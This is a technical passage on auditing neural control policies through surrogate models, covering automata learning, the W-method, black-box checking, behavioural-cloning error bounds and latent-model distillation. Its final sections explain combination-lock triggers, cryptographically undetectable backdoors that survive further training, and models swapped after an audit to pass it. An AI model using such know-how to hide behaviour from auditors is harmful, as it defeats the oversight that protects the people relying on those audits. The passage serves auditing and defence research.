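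If the hypothesis has n states and the policy has at most n + k, a policy that passes every test is equivalent to the hypothesis on input sequences of any length. The access sequences lead such a policy to n different states, because its outputs on the characterising sequences differ after each one. At most k states are left over. The shortest path from the first n states to a leftover state can only pass through other leftover states, so it has at most k inputs. Access sequences followed by up to k inputs therefore reach every state of the policy.

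From each of these states, the suite applies every next input, followed by the characterising sequences. If two tested sequences lead the policy to the same state, the policy gives the same answers to the characterising sequences after both. The hypothesis gave those answers too, so it must also be in the same state after both. Each state of the policy therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the hypothesis, with the same outputs and matching transitions, so no input sequence can distinguish the policy from the hypothesis.

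This answers the equivalence query only if the assumed number of states is correct. Muškardin warns that people tend to take this number from the specification, while faults in the implementation add states. Vaandrager and Melse add that every extra yes-or-no variable in an implementation can double the number of states. The auditor is therefore assuming that any fault is simple, which is close to what the audit was supposed to find out.

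A more cautious assumption requires many more tests. Their number is polynomial in the size of the hypothesis but exponential in k, since each additional state multiplies it by the number of inputs. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) worked with systems that have up to 200 inputs, and report in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* that this limits k to 2. At k = 2 there are 200³, or 8 million, combinations of inputs to try from each state.

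### Replacing the bound on the number of states

A *fault domain* is the set of machines that a tester considers possible. For the W-method, it was originally the set of machines with at most n + k states. Vaandrager and Melse instead propose the set of machines in which every state can be reached by an access sequence followed by at most k inputs. This limits how far away the extra states are but allows many more of them. In their example, a model of a TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the old domain for k = 2 includes machines with up to 57 states, while the new one includes machines with up to 9,309.

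They prove that the W-method's existing tests are complete for the larger domain, so the auditor gets a stronger conclusion without running more tests. They also give counterexamples for three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, whose suites are complete for the old domain but can miss faults in the larger one.

How often real faults fall within the new domain remains an open question. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues on a speed monitor and an airbag controller, in which W-method test suites detected considerably more faults than random testing, even among faults outside the domain the suites were built for. But both systems were conventional software, and a trained network may fail in other ways.

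The W-method also assumes that the policy is deterministic. Kocsis and colleagues generalise the method and work out test suites for non-deterministic automata and for automata with integer weights.

### Looking for the tenth request

Suppose the refund agent pays an unverified user's tenth consecutive request instead of the third. The policy now has 11 states, one for verified users and ten for unverified users who have been refused zero to nine times. L* again begins with the two-state hypothesis in which the agent pays only verified users. The equivalence query has to find a sequence of inputs on which this hypothesis and the policy differ.

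In the first case, the auditor samples sequences of ten inputs, with v, r and x equally likely at each step. Only one of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, ten requests in a row, reveals the fault. The first equivalence query uses 369 tests and has a 0.6% chance of including that sequence. A tenth query would use 993 tests and have a 1.7% chance.

The hypothesis is wrong on 0.0017% of the sequences, within the 1% the auditor agreed to tolerate, so the sampling guarantee holds here. In a billion runs with the same distribution, the agent would still make about 17,000 forbidden payments.

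For the W-method, the auditor has to allow nine extra states. The longest tests consist of ε or v, then any ten inputs, then r. There are 2 × 59,049 = 118,098 such sequences, of which 19,683 are prefixes of others. The remaining 98,415 tests contain about 1.14 million inputs. Exactly three of them reveal the fault: eleven requests; a reset and ten requests; and v, a reset and ten requests.

| Method | Number of tests | Chance of finding the fault |
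|---|---|---|
| Random ten-step sequences, first query | 369 | 0.6% |
| Random ten-step sequences, tenth query | 993 | 1.7% |
| Random ten-step sequences | 98,415 | 81% |
| Random ten-step sequences | about 177,000 | 95% |
| W-method, nine extra states | 98,415 | 100% |

The W-method turns out to be only modestly more efficient than random sampling with the same number of tests. It finds this fault mainly because it runs a hundred times as many tests as the formula asked for. Its real advantage is certainty, and that depends on the auditor having allowed enough extra states. (A suite for eight extra states would also catch this fault, because it happens to include ten requests in a row, but the guarantee would not cover it.)

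The suite for nine extra states also covers policies with more than 11 states. By Vaandrager and Melse's formula, it can rule out machines with up to 49,207 states, provided that every state is within nine inputs of an access sequence. This doesn't make the tenth request any easier to find, because the last of the ten unverified states is nine inputs away.

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical when the alphabet is larger or the fault appears later. If the agent accepted 20 kinds of message instead of three, the suite would grow to about 20 trillion tests. If it accepted three but the fault appeared on the twenty-first request, the suite would have about 17 billion. When the trigger could be any sequence of a given length, no choice of queries can reliably find it with far fewer tests.

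Knowing which inputs are suspicious helps far more. If the auditor draws r with probability 0.8 at each step, ten requests in a row occur in 10.7% of tests, and 27 tests give a 95% chance of finding the fault. If users began to behave the same way, a policy that passed the uniform test would make more than 100 million forbidden payments in a billion runs.

Muškardin describes a compromise called the Random-W method, in which each test combines an access sequence, a random middle part and a random member of the characterising set. The method scales well, and he regards such methods as the most reliable in practice, though they give no formal guarantee. It would help only a little here. From the initial state, nine random inputs followed by r reveal the fault one time in 19,683.

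### Black-box checking

Both substitutes search for any difference between the hypothesis and the policy, whether or not it matters. An auditor who wants to check a particular property can use that property to direct the search. Peled and colleagues proposed this approach, called black-box checking, for checking properties of an unknown implementation.

Each time the learner produces a hypothesis, a model checker looks for a sequence on which the hypothesis violates the property. If it finds one, the auditor replays the sequence on the policy, which either confirms a real fault or gives the learner a counterexample. The auditor uses random sampling or the W-method to look for other differences between the hypothesis and the policy only when the hypothesis satisfies the property.

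Suppose the refund agent should never pay more than three refunds in one session. In the two-state hypothesis, a verified user can collect refunds indefinitely, so the model checker returns vrrrr. The learner has never sent more than two requests in one sequence, but the hypothesis still predicts the agent's response to four. When the auditor replays vrrrr, the agent pays four times, so one extra query is enough to expose the fault.

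A confirmed violation is conclusive even if the hypothesis is wrong elsewhere. Replaying a trace works most directly for *safety* properties. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) defines these as properties whose violation a finite sequence can demonstrate. "The agent never pays an unverified user" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually answers every request" is not, because the answer might still come after any finite wait.

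A clean result has no such independent support. For the agent that pays the tenth request, the two-state hypothesis satisfies the rule against paying unverified users, so the model checker finds no violation. The auditor must then rely on the same tests as before, with the same 1.7% or 98,415 sequences. Black-box checking helps when the hypothesis already contains enough of the policy's behaviour to predict the violation, but this hypothesis omits the payment that breaks the rule.

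Many faults are easier to find than this one. Pellen and colleagues evaluated black-box checking on 77 models of network protocols and industrial controllers. Where the full model could be learned, checking every hypothesis found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final model. One system had 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to reveal that it violated 5 of its 17 properties. On 30 controller models too large to learn completely within the study's limits, the method still found 94% of the violations.

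These figures are good evidence that the method finds faults, but weaker evidence that a clean result can be trusted. The systems were simulations of finite-state models, most of which earlier researchers had obtained by automata learning, so their faults were mostly of a kind that learning can find. In most of the experiments, Pellen and colleagues also skipped the last round of testing once the hypothesis was correct, which they could tell by comparing it with the true model. An auditor of a neural policy has no such model, and so doesn't know when to stop testing.

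In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) studied Sancus, a processor design that isolates sensitive code from the rest of a system. Earlier work had proved a version of Sancus secure, but the proof was about a hand-written model. Busi and colleagues learned automata from the implementation itself and found new attacks that they could reproduce on it. They also rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches between the implementation and the proof. Limitations of their tool prevented it from finding the last one, so if that mismatch had been the only flaw, the tool would have reported none.

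When each run of the system is slow, most of the time goes into the tests that follow when model checking finds no violation. Shijubo and colleagues reduce the number of these tests by also checking the hypothesis against a stricter property than the original, for example by replacing "p or q" with "p and q". The hypothesis violates the stricter property more often, so the auditor has more sequences to replay and more chances to correct the hypothesis with few runs. On a model of a car's automatic transmission, this method was up to 66% faster.

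Replaying a trace is less straightforward if the policy acts at random. One forbidden payment still proves that the agent can make one, but a replay without a payment doesn't prove the hypothesis wrong. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, therefore learn a probabilistic model and compute the strategy for choosing inputs that makes a specified event most likely. They then run the real system many times with that strategy and test statistically whether the event occurs as often as the model predicts. If it does, they compare the model and the system on random inputs before accepting the estimate, so the result again depends on which sequences they sample.

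## Theory: what the accuracy of a cloned policy guarantees

L* and conformance testing require running the policy on input sequences the auditor chooses, while behavioural cloning can work from recorded runs alone. A clone is usually judged by its fidelity, meaning how often it chooses the same action as the policy, for example on 99.9% of the states in held-out recordings. But most properties worth checking concern whole runs, which can contain thousands of actions, so the auditor has to work out what 99.9% agreement per action implies for a whole run.

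### How small errors grow

A good cart-pole policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so recordings of it contain hardly any states where the pole leans far. If a clone pushes the wrong way once, the pole may lean further than it ever did in the recordings. The clone has no data on such states, so it is more likely to make another mistake and tip the pole further.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short calculation of how a clone's errors compound. Let ε be the probability that the clone errs at any one step, and T the number of steps. The clone makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, the remaining T − t + 1 steps are all bad. Summing over t gives at most T²ε bad steps on average. With ε = 0.001, the average is 4.9 bad steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the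 length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. If errors had no effect on later states, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. If the clone π̂ disagrees with the policy π on a fraction ε of the states that π visits, then

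J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

In some environments the extra cost really does grow this fast, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

An auditor worries that the policy does worse than the clone that passed the check, whereas people who train clones worry about the reverse. The bound covers the auditor's case too, because it holds for every cost between 0 and 1. Applying it to one minus the cost gives J(π) ≤ J(π̂) + T²ε.

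One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that the mistake can affect. The second factor disappears if the auditor only asks whether a violation occurs during the run. If the clone and the policy are both deterministic, they behave identically until they first disagree, and the probability that they disagree anywhere in a run is at most Tε. The probability of any event therefore differs between them by at most Tε. This bound is still weak, because a fidelity of 99.9% over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would require a clone that disagrees with the policy on at most one state in a million.

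### Querying the policy where the clone goes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to fill the gap in the recordings. The auditor trains a first clone on recorded runs of the policy. The clone then acts in the environment, and the auditor queries the policy for its action in each state the clone reaches. The auditor adds these actions to the dataset and trains a new clone on the whole dataset. After several rounds, the auditor keeps the clone that does best on validation data. For cart-pole, the dataset now includes states in which the pole leans and the pushes the network would use to correct them. VIPER, the method Bastani and colleagues used to extract their decision trees, builds on DAgger.

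With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from T²ε to about uTε, where ε is now the error on the states that the clones visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy recovers within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. An auditor usually doesn't know u, because u depends on how the policy behaves in states it rarely reaches, and the audit is partly meant to find that out.

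DAgger also needs more access than plain cloning. The policy has to answer queries, and the clone has to run in the real environment or a simulator, so stored logs are not enough.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied environments with |S| states and T time steps, where the policy may follow a different rule at each step. Cloning a deterministic policy from N recorded runs loses at most on the order of |S|T²/N in expected reward. They proved that no method can improve on this rate in every environment, even if it acts in the environment for N runs and queries the policy along the way, as DAgger does. Some states never come up in those runs, so the learner doesn't know what the policy would do there or where each action would lead. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, reducing the loss to one step's reward takes about 10 million runs, ignoring constant factors.

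When the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to actions, an algorithm from Rajaraman and colleagues reduces the loss for a deterministic policy to the order of |S|T^1.5/N, ten times less in this example. The limit does not apply to an auditor who can put the policy directly into any state, because the proof relies on states that the learner never gets to query.

### A bound on whole runs

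Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a stronger guarantee from recordings alone by changing the training loss and measuring error over whole runs. The learner picks the policy π from a candidate set Π with the smallest total *log loss*, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded state-action pairs (s, a). Language models are trained on the same loss. Minimizing it selects the candidate that makes the recorded actions most probable.

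Each candidate, acting in the environment, produces a probability distribution over complete runs. Let P be the policy's distribution and P̂ the clone's. Their squared Hellinger distance is

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √P̂(τ))², summed over all runs τ.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. Foster and colleagues prove that if Π is finite and contains the policy, then with probability at least 1 − d,

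D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/d) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs.

The number of steps, T, does not appear in this formula, but it can affect the result through the size of Π. If the candidate policies may follow a different rule at each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues use this fact to reconcile their result with the earlier limit. A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so log |Π| need not grow with T. Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated walking robot and an Atari player on runs of different lengths. With rewards adjusted for length, the clones fell no further behind the originals on longer runs.

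### What the bound means for an audit

An auditor wants to know how much the probability of an event, such as a forbidden payment at any point in a run, can differ between the clone and the policy. The largest such difference over all events is the *total variation distance*, which equals ½ Σ |P − P̂|. Each term |P − P̂| is the product of |√P − √P̂| and √P + √P̂, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total variation distance is at most D. For every event E, therefore,

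|P(E) − P̂(E)| ≤ √(2 log(|Π|/d) / n).

Suppose log(|Π|/d) = 100. Then 20,000 recorded runs bound the gap by 0.1. If a model checker proves that the clone never makes a forbidden payment, the auditor can conclude that the policy makes one in at most 10% of runs. Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes 200 million runs, because halving the gap requires four times as many runs.

Cloning a deterministic policy takes far fewer runs. Foster and colleagues show that the probability that the clone and a deterministic policy choose different actions at any point in a run is at most 4D². In the same example, this bound is 800/n, which is 0.04 after 20,000 runs and 0.001 after 800,000.

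A value of 100 allows only a small class. With d = 0.05, it covers roughly the decision trees of one fixed shape with 14 tests, where each test uses one of 8 features and one of 64 thresholds, and each leaf selects one of two actions. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. A gap of 0.1 would then take 4.4 billion runs. Foster and colleagues also give versions of the bound for infinite classes, which don't rely on a simple count of policies.

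As with random sampling, counting violations in the recordings gives the auditor a much stronger bound for a single property than the clone does. If none of the 20,000 runs contains a violation, the policy's violation rate is below 0.015% with 95% confidence. The clone's bound, however, covers every event at once.

### Continuous actions

These results are of little use when actions are continuous. Two steering commands that differ by a thousandth of a degree are different actions, so a deterministic clone may never match the policy exactly, and the Hellinger distance between their runs can reach its maximum. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) raises this objection to applying Foster and colleagues' results to continuous control.

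Small differences can also grow faster than T². According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error of a broad range of cloning methods can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and longer recordings do not prevent this.

Predicting actions from earlier states reduces the growth in error. In a setting with continuous actions studied in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of a clone that looks only at the current state can grow as 2^T over T steps. If the clone instead commits to k actions at a time and predicts all of them well, the bound is of order (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and k = 5, this reduces the worst-case growth from a factor of about a million to about 1,300. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues cloned also had continuous actions, but its clones did no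 worse on longer runs.

### When no candidate matches the policy

The guarantee for log-loss cloning requires Π, the class of candidate policies, to contain the network's policy. Auditors usually pick a class such as small decision trees because a solver can check them, but there is no reason to expect any such tree to act exactly like the network. If none does, more data leads the learner to the candidate that best fits the recordings but does not eliminate the difference between that candidate and the network.

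Suppose the refund agent that pays an unverified user's tenth consecutive request receives ten requests from an unverified user in 1% of sessions and just one in the rest. The auditor has 1,000 candidates, which cannot count requests and differ only in how often they pay unverified users. Log-loss training selects the candidate that pays 0.9% of these users' requests, the overall rate in the recordings. The policy pays a tenth request in 1% of sessions and the clone does so in about 0.01%, a gap of almost one percentage point. With a million recorded sessions and d = 0.05, the formula wrongly gives a maximum gap of 0.45 points.

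The clone may not even be close to the best policy in the class it was chosen from. Rohatgi and Block (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that log-loss training can do worse than that policy by a factor that grows with the number of steps, T. A more robust version limits this factor to roughly T, but they prove that no step-by-step objective of this kind can avoid a factor of order T.

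The auditor can avoid the assumption by testing the finished clone on new recordings. If both clone and policy are deterministic, the auditor counts the runs in which they differ at any step. As with the sampling bound for automata, if about 3,000 new runs contain no difference, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a difference in a run is at most 0.001. Foster and colleagues prove that this probability is the same whether the clone or the policy controls the run, so the auditor can estimate it from recordings of the policy alone. Finding a simple clone that passes is difficult. If errors are independent, a clone with 99.9% fidelity differs from the policy at some step in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

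### When a simple surrogate is easy to find

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studies when a simple model can replace a complicated one and what resources this requires. In *PAC-distillation*, the algorithm receives the original model, for example as a network's weights, and random inputs from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − d, it must return a simple model that differs from the original on at most a fraction e of inputs from that distribution. Ordinary PAC learning is harder because the algorithm receives only the random inputs and the original model's answers to them.

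If the simple class can match every original model to any desired accuracy, the algorithm needs on the order of log(1/d)/e inputs, however large the two classes are. For e = 0.001 and d = 0.05, that is about 3,000, ignoring constant factors. The error e is per input, so an auditor has to multiply it by T to bound the gap for a whole run. If the simple class cannot match the original, the algorithm can only look for the best approximation, and for some classes no finite number of inputs is enough to find it.

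Even when a few examples are enough to learn a surrogate, computing it can be hard. The computation is easy if the network's output depends on only a few of its input variables. If it depends on 3 of 100 yes-or-no variables, a few dozen queries can identify the three and the rule that combines them, again ignoring constants. Learning the same rule from noisy random examples probably takes on the order of a million operations. But finding a decision tree from queries alone is NP-hard, even if the network computes one.

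Boix-Adserà gets around this by also using the network's internal activations. The method assumes that for every partial path through the hidden tree, such as "input 3 is on and input 8 is off", a linear function of the activations can show whether an input follows that path. The algorithm extends candidate paths one test at a time, keeps those it can detect in the activations, and then assembles the best tree from them. This takes time polynomial in the tree's size for uniformly random inputs, but exponential in the tree's depth for other distributions.

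Boix-Adserà tested the method on 20 networks that had learned random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 inputs. At the widest search setting for each depth, every extracted tree agreed with the original on at least 97% of inputs. At depth 5, the algorithm examined only 0.02% of the possible paths. But these networks were designed to learn small trees, and a control policy may not contain one.

### Latent models and bisimulation

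*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses runs of the policy to learn both a surrogate and the model of the environment that a model checker needs, a finite Markov decision process. An encoder maps each continuous state to one of finitely many *latent states*, which are strings of 9 to 16 bits. Some of these bits record facts that matter to the property, such as whether the pole has fallen. The method also learns the rewards and transition probabilities between latent states. The surrogate is a distilled policy that takes only the latent state as input.

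The standard for a good latent model is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if each action leads from both to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. A learned model of a continuous environment will not meet this standard exactly, so Delgrange and colleagues bound the distance from it with two losses:

- The reward loss is the average difference between the true reward and the reward in the latent model.
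- The transition loss L is the average total variation distance between the true distribution of the next latent state and the one the model predicts.

Both are averages over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. For events such as reaching a failure state, the method uses a *discounted* probability, which weights an event at step t by γᵗ. The average gap between the real environment and the latent model is then at most γL/(1 − γ).

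To estimate the transition loss L, the auditor runs the distilled policy in the real environment and, at each step, records one minus the probability that the latent model assigned to the next latent state. The average over about 33,400 steps is within 0.01 of its expected value with 99.5% confidence. This expected value is an upper bound on L, but it can be far above L. If the environment moves to one of two latent states with equal probability, even a perfect model scores 0.5, although its L is 0.

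On five standard control tasks, the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, but most of the estimated transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) minimised the losses directly during training, which made distillation up to ten times faster. They then computed the discounted probability of failure in each latent model, with γ = 0.99. The last column below gives the bound calculated from their transition losses.

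| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Failure probability in the latent model | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds constrains the real failure rate. A bound of 0.1 would require a transition loss of about 0.001. The latent models may be far more accurate than the bounds suggest, but the guarantee doesn't show it. The bound is also an average over visited states, so even a small bound would only weakly limit the error in a state that the distilled policy rarely reaches.

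Even with much smaller losses, the guarantee would cover only the distilled policy, as both papers state. Measuring the losses on the original policy's runs would not extend the guarantee to that policy, because it needs real states as input and so a model checker cannot run it in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues add that the distilled policy can be more robust than the original, which may hide the original's lack of robustness in an audit. To draw a conclusion about the original policy, the auditor has to add the probability that the two policies differ somewhere in a run, which the losses do not measure.

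*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) avoids distillation by training the policy on latent states from the start. In the paper's tests, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding moving obstacles, and its observed success rates were close to those the latent model predicted. But the method cannot audit a network that somebody else has already trained.

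## Theory: behaviour that queries cannot rule out

The refund agent's fault, paying an unverified user's tenth consecutive request, was hard to find because very few input sequences reveal it. A fault triggered by a longer sequence that is harder to guess can be impossible for any auditor to find using queries alone.

### The combination lock

In automata theory, a *combination lock* is a machine that behaves normally except after one secret sequence of inputs. Edward Moore discussed such machines in 1956, in an early paper on what experiments can reveal about a finite-state machine.

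Suppose the agent accepts k different inputs and makes a forbidden payment only when a session begins with one particular sequence of L inputs. This trigger could be any of N = k^L sequences. Until the auditor tries it, the agent answers every query as it would if there were no trigger, so earlier answers don't help the auditor choose the next query. Adapting the queries therefore works no better than fixing a list of different sequences in advance. If every sequence is equally likely to be the trigger, a list of q different sequences contains it with probability q/N.

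If the secret works at any point in a session, a session of t inputs tests up to t − L + 1 sequences. The chance of success is then at most the total number of inputs sent divided by N.

| Number of inputs (k) | Length of secret (L) | Possible secrets (N) | Chance of finding it in a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.03% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 100% |
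| 50,000 | 2 | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 6 trillion |

A small language model has an alphabet of about 50,000 tokens, the words and word pieces it reads. At a thousand queries per second, an auditor would need about 100 million years to have an even chance of finding a four-token secret.

Angluin proved a worst-case version for two inputs. An imaginary opponent answers the queries without choosing a secret in advance. It starts with a list of all 2^L strings, answers "no" to each query and crosses the queried string off. Every string still on the list fits all the answers so far, and each query removes at most one, so the auditor needs 2^L − 1 queries to be sure of the secret, or 1,048,575 for L = 20.

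L* learns small machines with few queries because the teacher answers equivalence queries with counterexamples when the proposed machine is wrong. L* first proposes that the machine never departs from its normal behaviour, and the counterexample reveals the secret. *Module DFA-Examples.DFA-Restricted-Bound*, a computer-checked proof based on Angluin's argument, shows that if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no", the number of queries needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. A machine that recognises a secret of length L has only L + 2 states, so assuming a small machine, as the W-method does, doesn't make the search feasible.

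A learner can still achieve a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for the lock, because the guarantee allows faults that are rare in the sampled distribution. Angluin shows that the number of random samples needed grows only in proportion to L. For L = 20, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, about 3,400 samples are enough. If the secret doesn't appear among them, the learner can guess any string it has not yet seen, and even a wrong guess will probably meet the standard.

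### Clues that shorten the search

The figure q/N applies when the auditor has no idea which sequences are more likely to be the trigger. An auditor who has some idea can try the most likely sequences first, and the chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of those tried. If there is a 50% chance that the trigger is one of 10,000 dates, company names and similar phrases, then trying all 10,000 gives a 50% chance of finding it, however large N is.

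A combination lock also gives no sign of a near miss, but a neural network might. Suppose the auditor can read the agent's action probabilities, and each correct input, starting with the first, visibly raises the probability of a payment. The auditor can then find the secret one position at a time with at most k × L queries, which is 60 for the 20-step lock with three inputs and 200,000 for the four-token secret.

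Limiting a policy's memory helps the auditor if it limits how many past inputs can affect the agent's actions. If an action depends only on the last eight inputs, and each input has three possible values, the auditor can try all 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of eight and learn how the agent responds to any input sequence. A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is a limit of this kind, but it is far too long for such a search. Limiting the amount of memory helps much less, because five bits are enough to store the 22 states of a 20-step lock.

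A company can also restrict the inputs that reach the agent. If users choose from a form with 50 options, and the system clears the agent's memory after every two choices, there are only 2,500 possible sessions to test. The result applies only when the agent is used through that form.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a designer who tries to leave the auditor no such clues. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

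A *backdoor* in their sense consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier h̃ and produces the key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite decision. With the two decisions written as +1 and −1, and γ as the largest change allowed,

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x) and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

Whether a backdoor is detectable depends on what an honest model would look like, so the definition compares h̃ with a model h from an ordinary training algorithm. A test A examines a model and either accepts or rejects it. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every test A that runs in polynomial time,

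|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃]| is negligible.

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is the security parameter, which sets how hard the backdoor is to break. The test can only query the model under *black-box* undetectability, while under *white-box* undetectability it also receives the model's complete description, including the weights.

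Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The theorem requires only that one exists, so it could still hold if any particular encryption scheme were broken.

This applies to surrogates because the whole audit, in which the auditor queries the model, learns a surrogate, checks it and gives a verdict, can be treated as one test. If the audit takes polynomial time, it will almost always give the backdoored model the same verdict as the honest one. An audit that passes honest models will therefore almost always pass backdoored ones too, whichever learning algorithm it uses. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

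The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that someone who has seen many pairs of original and altered inputs still cannot create a new pair that has the key's effect. If an auditor finds an altered application in the bank's logs, replaying it can confirm the wrong decision but doesn't help the auditor find other altered applications.

The theorem is about classifiers, which make one decision per input. A policy with two actions and no memory, like the one for cart-pole, has this form, and for a policy with memory we can treat the whole history as the input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, assuming the attacker has a steganographic function, which can hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

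All of this requires a designer who plants the backdoor on purpose. The theorem is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar, so it matters most to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. The inputs also have to be long enough to hold the hidden signal. If there are only 2,500 possible sessions, the auditor can try them all, so cryptography can't keep the backdoor hidden.

### Reading the weights, or disabling the backdoor

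Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide their black-box backdoor from inspection of the network, so an auditor with internal access may notice it. Even then, finding an input that triggers it is infeasible without the key. The auditor could reject the model without being able to show it misbehaving.

White-box undetectable backdoors also exist, under narrower conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for *random Fourier features*, a method for training a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The designer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The construction doesn't cover most neural policies, because they are trained by gradient descent that adjusts all the weights.

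The result of Kalavasis and colleagues applies to any training procedure, provided that the developer *obfuscates* the finished network, rewriting it so that its code is very hard to understand but its outputs stay the same. They assume that one-way functions exist, as does a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An auditor could refuse to certify obfuscated networks, but developers might object because obfuscation can protect trade secrets and private training data.

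It may also be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change from x to x′, the averages for the two inputs are nearly equal, so the key no longer works. This holds for any model, even a maliciously designed one. The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, and more noise makes it less accurate. A designer who knows the noise level can also build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

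Averaging suits numerical inputs such as the angle of a pole, but it is harder to apply to a customer's message because a small random change of wording can alter the request. Averaging also replaces the original policy instead of auditing it.

Further training is a less dependable way to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a designer can convert any network into one that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The new network has the same outputs and a similar size, with one extra layer.

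Another option is to require the developer to prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the random-features backdoor enters only through them. Such a proof would do little to protect a client who relies on the developer to choose the algorithm.

### Models that change after the audit

A developer who sees the auditor's queries can pass the audit in a simpler way, without cryptography. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game that Yan and Zhang introduced. A company tells the auditor which class of models it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. The auditor queries the company's model on a set of inputs S. The company may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers on S. It has to keep those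 answers because the auditor could repeat the queries.

The auditor wants to measure *demographic parity*, μ, which is the share of one group that receives a positive decision minus the share of the other group that does. It ranges from −1 to 1. The auditor's remaining uncertainty is the *diameter*, the largest gap in μ between two models in the class that both match the recorded answers.

The diameter also limits how far a surrogate's μ can be from the policy's, if the surrogate belongs to the class and reproduces every recorded answer. Such a surrogate and the policy are both among the models used to define the diameter.

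For a finite input space and a class that contains every possible function, Godinot and colleagues prove that

diameter = 2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. In such a class, the answer on one input implies nothing about any other. One model that fits the answers could approve everyone in the first group whom the auditor didn't query and reject everyone in the second, while another could do the reverse. Only the number of queries in each group matters, so no strategy can beat a random sample with the same shares. An auditor who has queried 10% of each group is left with a diameter of 1.8 out of 2. Getting down to 0.1 would take 95% of all inputs. An auditor who doesn't know the model class is in the same position, since any function is then possible.

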